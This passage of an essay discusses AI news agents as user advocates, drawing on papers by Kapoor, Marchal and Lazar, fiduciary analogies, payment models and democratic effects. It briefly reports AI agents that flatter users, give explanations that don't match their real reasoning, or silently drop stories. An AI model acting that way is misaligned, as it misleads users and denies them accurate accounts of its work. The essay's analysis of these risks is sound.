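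Such an advocate would have prevented the Grok incident, because no company employee could have rewritten its instructions. But whoever trained the model could still influence it. Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese open models have to comply with the Communist Party's rules, and the strongest open models are now Chinese. A tenant who asks about her own council may never notice this influence, but someone who follows news about Taiwan might get a slanted briefing even from an agent that she fully controls.

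Kapoor and colleagues answer several objections. One is that platform agents may never become reliable or cheap enough to matter. That was a fair point in early 2025, but companies now sell these agents to millions of people. Another is that people may prefer platform agents for their convenience and better security. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can be more or less independent of platforms, and that society should move as far towards advocates as it safely can.

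A harder objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. AI systems misread instructions, or follow them in ways nobody wanted. A company that starts out serving users may also stop when it needs money. And most earlier attempts to end the dominance of big platforms have failed. Kapoor and colleagues admit all this. They argue that agents have better prospects than earlier challengers because an agent can gather posts from several networks into one place, so its user doesn't have to persuade her friends to move with her.

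Critics can also say that advocates do nothing about criminals who use agents, or about the effects of millions of agents interacting. Kapoor and colleagues answer that they are addressing only the harms of platform agents, and that advocates would be a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. The claim that nobody loses seems too optimistic, because an advocate that reads a newspaper's site and strips out the adverts helps its user at the newspaper's expense. A rule against blocking agents would also hurt publishers if regulators applied it to news sites as well as platforms, because publishers that have refused agents would have to let them in.

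They do suggest a way to pay publishers. An agent could read an article, decide whether it was worth the price and, if not, provably forget it, so the publisher would have given nothing away. Readers would not have to decide whether each article is worth 20 pence. But a local site might find that agents paid for its scoops but never for its routine reports of council meetings, which cost just as much to produce.

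### Google's criteria for a trustworthy agent

An agent that is loyal to its user can still be bad at its job. In their March 2026 paper, Marchal and colleagues ask what would make "epistemic AI agents" trustworthy. They define these as AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input and change what other people can find out. All eight authors work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they are proposing standards for a kind of product their employer sells.

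Their first criterion is competence that others can test. An agent should be able to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree. It should also keep up with events. When it learns there is a new pope, for instance, it should update what it reports about the Church's views as well as the pope's name. Outside testers can check much of this, and Full Fact's daily questions are a good model. The tenant can add a few questions about her own city, which a national test will probably leave out.

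Marchal and colleagues also want an agent's claims to be open to refutation. They call for an audit trail that shows how the agent reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. The agent should also state what would prove the conclusion wrong. A briefing might report that the rent cap takes effect in April, cite the minutes, and add that this will be false if the council rejects the cap at its final vote in March, which the tenant could check herself.

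She couldn't check whether the audit trail was accurate. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models often produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how they actually reached an answer. Only researchers with access to a model's internal workings might be able to compare the two, and their methods may not work on the largest models. Explanations can also backfire, since some people trust a system more just because it offers one. An audit trail for claims also doesn't cover stories the agent left out, so the agent would need to log those too, as MuninAI does with the research papers it rejects.

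The third criterion is virtuous conduct, which includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues say that only behaviour matters here, so they don't need to settle whether an AI agent has a character. Auditors can measure some of this behaviour, such as whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A single reader sees too few claims to measure that well, but she can ask about a council meeting that never took place and see whether the agent makes up a result.

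Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural records that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain these collections and could check them. A city library, for example, could keep the council's minutes and the back issues of the two-person site in a sanctuary, so that agents and readers could compare new claims with a reliable record.

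To protect readers' skills, the proposal relies on education and on agents that support people's reasoning without replacing it. An agent might ask the tenant what she makes of a vote before it offers an analysis. Nobody can yet check whether this works, and Marchal and colleagues warn that deskilling may take years to show.

These criteria don't require an agent to be loyal to its user. An agent could be competent, show its evidence and never say anything false, and still choose true stories that suited the company behind it. Marchal and colleagues criticise business models that depend on keeping users hooked, and they would prefer that no single company owned AI-powered knowledge systems. But under their criteria, Google could call an agent trustworthy while still controlling it. The proposal by Kapoor and colleagues has the opposite gap, since an agent can serve only its user and still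 get the news wrong. Kapoor also has a tie to Mozilla, which makes a browser that competes with Google's, so both papers come from people with something at stake.

### Loyal to her wishes, her interests or other people

The instruction to "act only in the user's interests" is ambiguous. Suppose the tenant believes that new building always pushes rents up and enjoys reading that she is right. An agent that follows her wishes will send her more articles that agree with her and may praise her for seeing through the developers. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less reliable and more likely to flatter. An advocate has no advertisers to please, but if its maker trains it on users' ratings, it can still learn to flatter them.

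An agent loyal to her interests would show her the evidence against her view. But then it has to decide what is good for her, and she may find it preachy. Lazar would let attention guardians be "modestly paternalistic" as long as they are open about it. That seems reasonable when the agent adds something. If it adds a study she didn't ask for and labels it "outside your usual reading", she can see what it has done and can skip the study or turn the feature off. Removing stories for her own good is much harder to defend. If the agent decides that stories about evictions upset her and leaves them out, she can't object because she won't know they are missing. An agent should therefore remove stories for her own good only if she has asked it to.

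Loyalty to one user can also harm others. An agent that served only the letting agency would search the news for applicants' names as asked, and the woman at the rent protest would lose her flat as a result. Even harmless users have reason to want some limits on that loyalty, because a strictly loyal agent wouldn't include random local stories for the city's benefit unless its user asked.

Lazar himself has argued that the distribution of attention isn't just a private matter. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024) defines communication as one party expressing something and another attending to it. A society can therefore guarantee free speech and still leave some people with no audience. The two-person site is no better off when a million loyal agents never open it than when one disloyal platform hides it.

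Marchal and colleagues suggest a compromise. All agents would share a small set of fixed limits, such as refusing to incite violence. Beyond those, an agent would offer context that serves the wider public and leave the final choice to its user. If a user wanted to explore the theory that the Earth is flat, the agent would explain it and mention that it is false. The compromise wouldn't have helped the woman at the protest, who would still need the law because the letting agency broke none of the obvious limits.

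### Lawyers, trustees and the bill

The law has long had rules for people hired to act for others. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own within the job they have taken on. A lawyer's client decides what she wants, such as whether to settle or go to trial. The lawyer advises her, even when the advice is unwelcome, keeps her secrets, and turns down work that would create a conflict of interest. But the lawyer may not lie to the court or help the client commit fraud.

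A trustee looks after property for a beneficiary who may be a child, and so follows the terms of the trust and the beneficiary's interests even when the beneficiary wants something else. Trustees must keep accounts and generally may not profit from their position without permission.

The tenant is a competent adult, so her agent should treat her as a lawyer treats a client. She decides what to follow, and the agent tells her when she may be missing something. The agent should also keep records, as a trustee must, by logging the headlines it drops so that she can check how it used its discretion.

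The comparison with a lawyer is weakest on enforcement. A client can sue a disloyal lawyer, and a regulator can end the lawyer's career. Neither threat deters software, so the duties would have to fall on the company that runs it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent's credentials could certify that it has a fiduciary duty to its user. This would help only if somebody tested the agent before issuing the credentials and could revoke them later.

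One company may also run agents for the tenant and her landlord. A law firm generally couldn't act for both in a dispute. Two copies of an agent could perhaps serve both fairly if they share no information, just as a library can lend books to both sides. But if the landlord pays for the premium version, the tenant may be at a disadvantage even without shared information.

Somebody also has to pay for the agent. If advertisers pay, the old conflict of interest returns. A subscription is better, but the company would still be tempted to take commissions. Suppose the tenant pays £10 a month and spends £2,000 a year through her agent. A 5% commission would earn the company another £100 a year, nearly as much as the £120 she pays in subscription fees. Her contract would have to rule out commissions, and she would need some way to find out if the company broke it. A subscription also excludes people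 who can't afford one, and they may be the people who depend most on an agent that is free because it also serves someone else.

Public money would solve that problem but create a conflict of interest, because the agent would report on the government that funded it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to pay for models and computing power. This is safer than having governments run the news agents, provided that officials have no say over how the models treat political subjects. A tenants' union could also pay for an agent for its members, who would have to accept that the union had its own view of rent caps but would know what that view was.

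### What agents could do for a democracy

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) consider what happens when whole societies use AI agents. They are sceptical of many familiar fears. New media have always caused panic about brainwashing, political adverts change few votes, and AI-generated fakes had by then done little damage to democracy compared with other threats.

Lazar and Cuéllar think agents that form relationships with people differ from adverts, because people are more easily influenced by someone they trust and want to please than by a stranger. Winning a person's trust used to take too much work for anyone to do it to millions of people at once. An AI companion could do it with little effort, and somebody could later take control of the companion and exploit that trust. They admit that nobody knows yet how well this would work. A morning briefing is less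 intimate than a companion, but after ninety mornings the tenant is in the habit of believing it, and a new owner could take advantage of that.

They also describe three ways agents could help. As "cognitive prosthetics", they could help people work out their goals and stick to them. As shields, they could warn people about manipulation and protect them from surveillance. As advocates, they could press people's claims against companies and governments and take on some of the tedious work of organising. The tenant's agent might discover that 30 neighbours have had the same illegal rent increase and, with everyone's permission, help them find a date to meet.

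But she should go to the meeting herself. Lazar and Cuéllar think, as Lazar and Manuali did, that taking part is valuable in itself. Citizens who meet those they disagree with may come to see a decision from a more public point of view, while an agent that attends in their place can only report the views they already had. Using agents to speak for people excluded from politics would be a poor substitute for including them. Lazar and Cuéllar also warn against assuming that people may delegate to an AI agent any task they could lawfully delegate to another person, because agents work at a speed and scale that no person can match.

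Loyal agents are still no remedy for weak institutions. Lazar and Cuéllar think that restoring courts, parliaments, parties and public-service media is more urgent than any technical fix. In the tenant's city, that includes paying someone to attend council meetings, because even a perfectly loyal agent can't tell her about a vote that nobody reported.

### What a reader can get in 2026

Muse and Dots don't meet the conditions for an agent advocate. Both run on computers their makers control, and a user can't stop Meta or OpenAI from changing the model or its hidden instructions. They have some of the right features, such as Muse's record of its actions, but these only let the user watch an agent that its maker still owns.

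A technically skilled reader can get closer to an agent that serves only her by building her own. She can run an open model on her own computer, write all its instructions and have it log every headline it leaves out. Nobody else can then change it overnight. It will probably be less capable than the best commercial agents, and unless she gives it a list of sites to visit, it will depend on a search engine run by a company with its own interests. She will also have to keep it working and protect it from hijacking. Most people would find this too much work. Maes and Kozierok expected the same of agents that users had to program themselves.

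Everyone else can at least make it easier to switch agents. The tenant can keep her instructions in a separate document, including the subjects she follows, the sources she wants checked and her rule for ordering stories. Every few months she can give the document to a rival company's agent for a week and compare the two briefings. The rival agent won't have everything her usual one has learned about her, so its briefing may be worse at first. But if it keeps finding council decisions that hers has left out, she has a good reason to switch, and the document already contains most of what she needs to do so.
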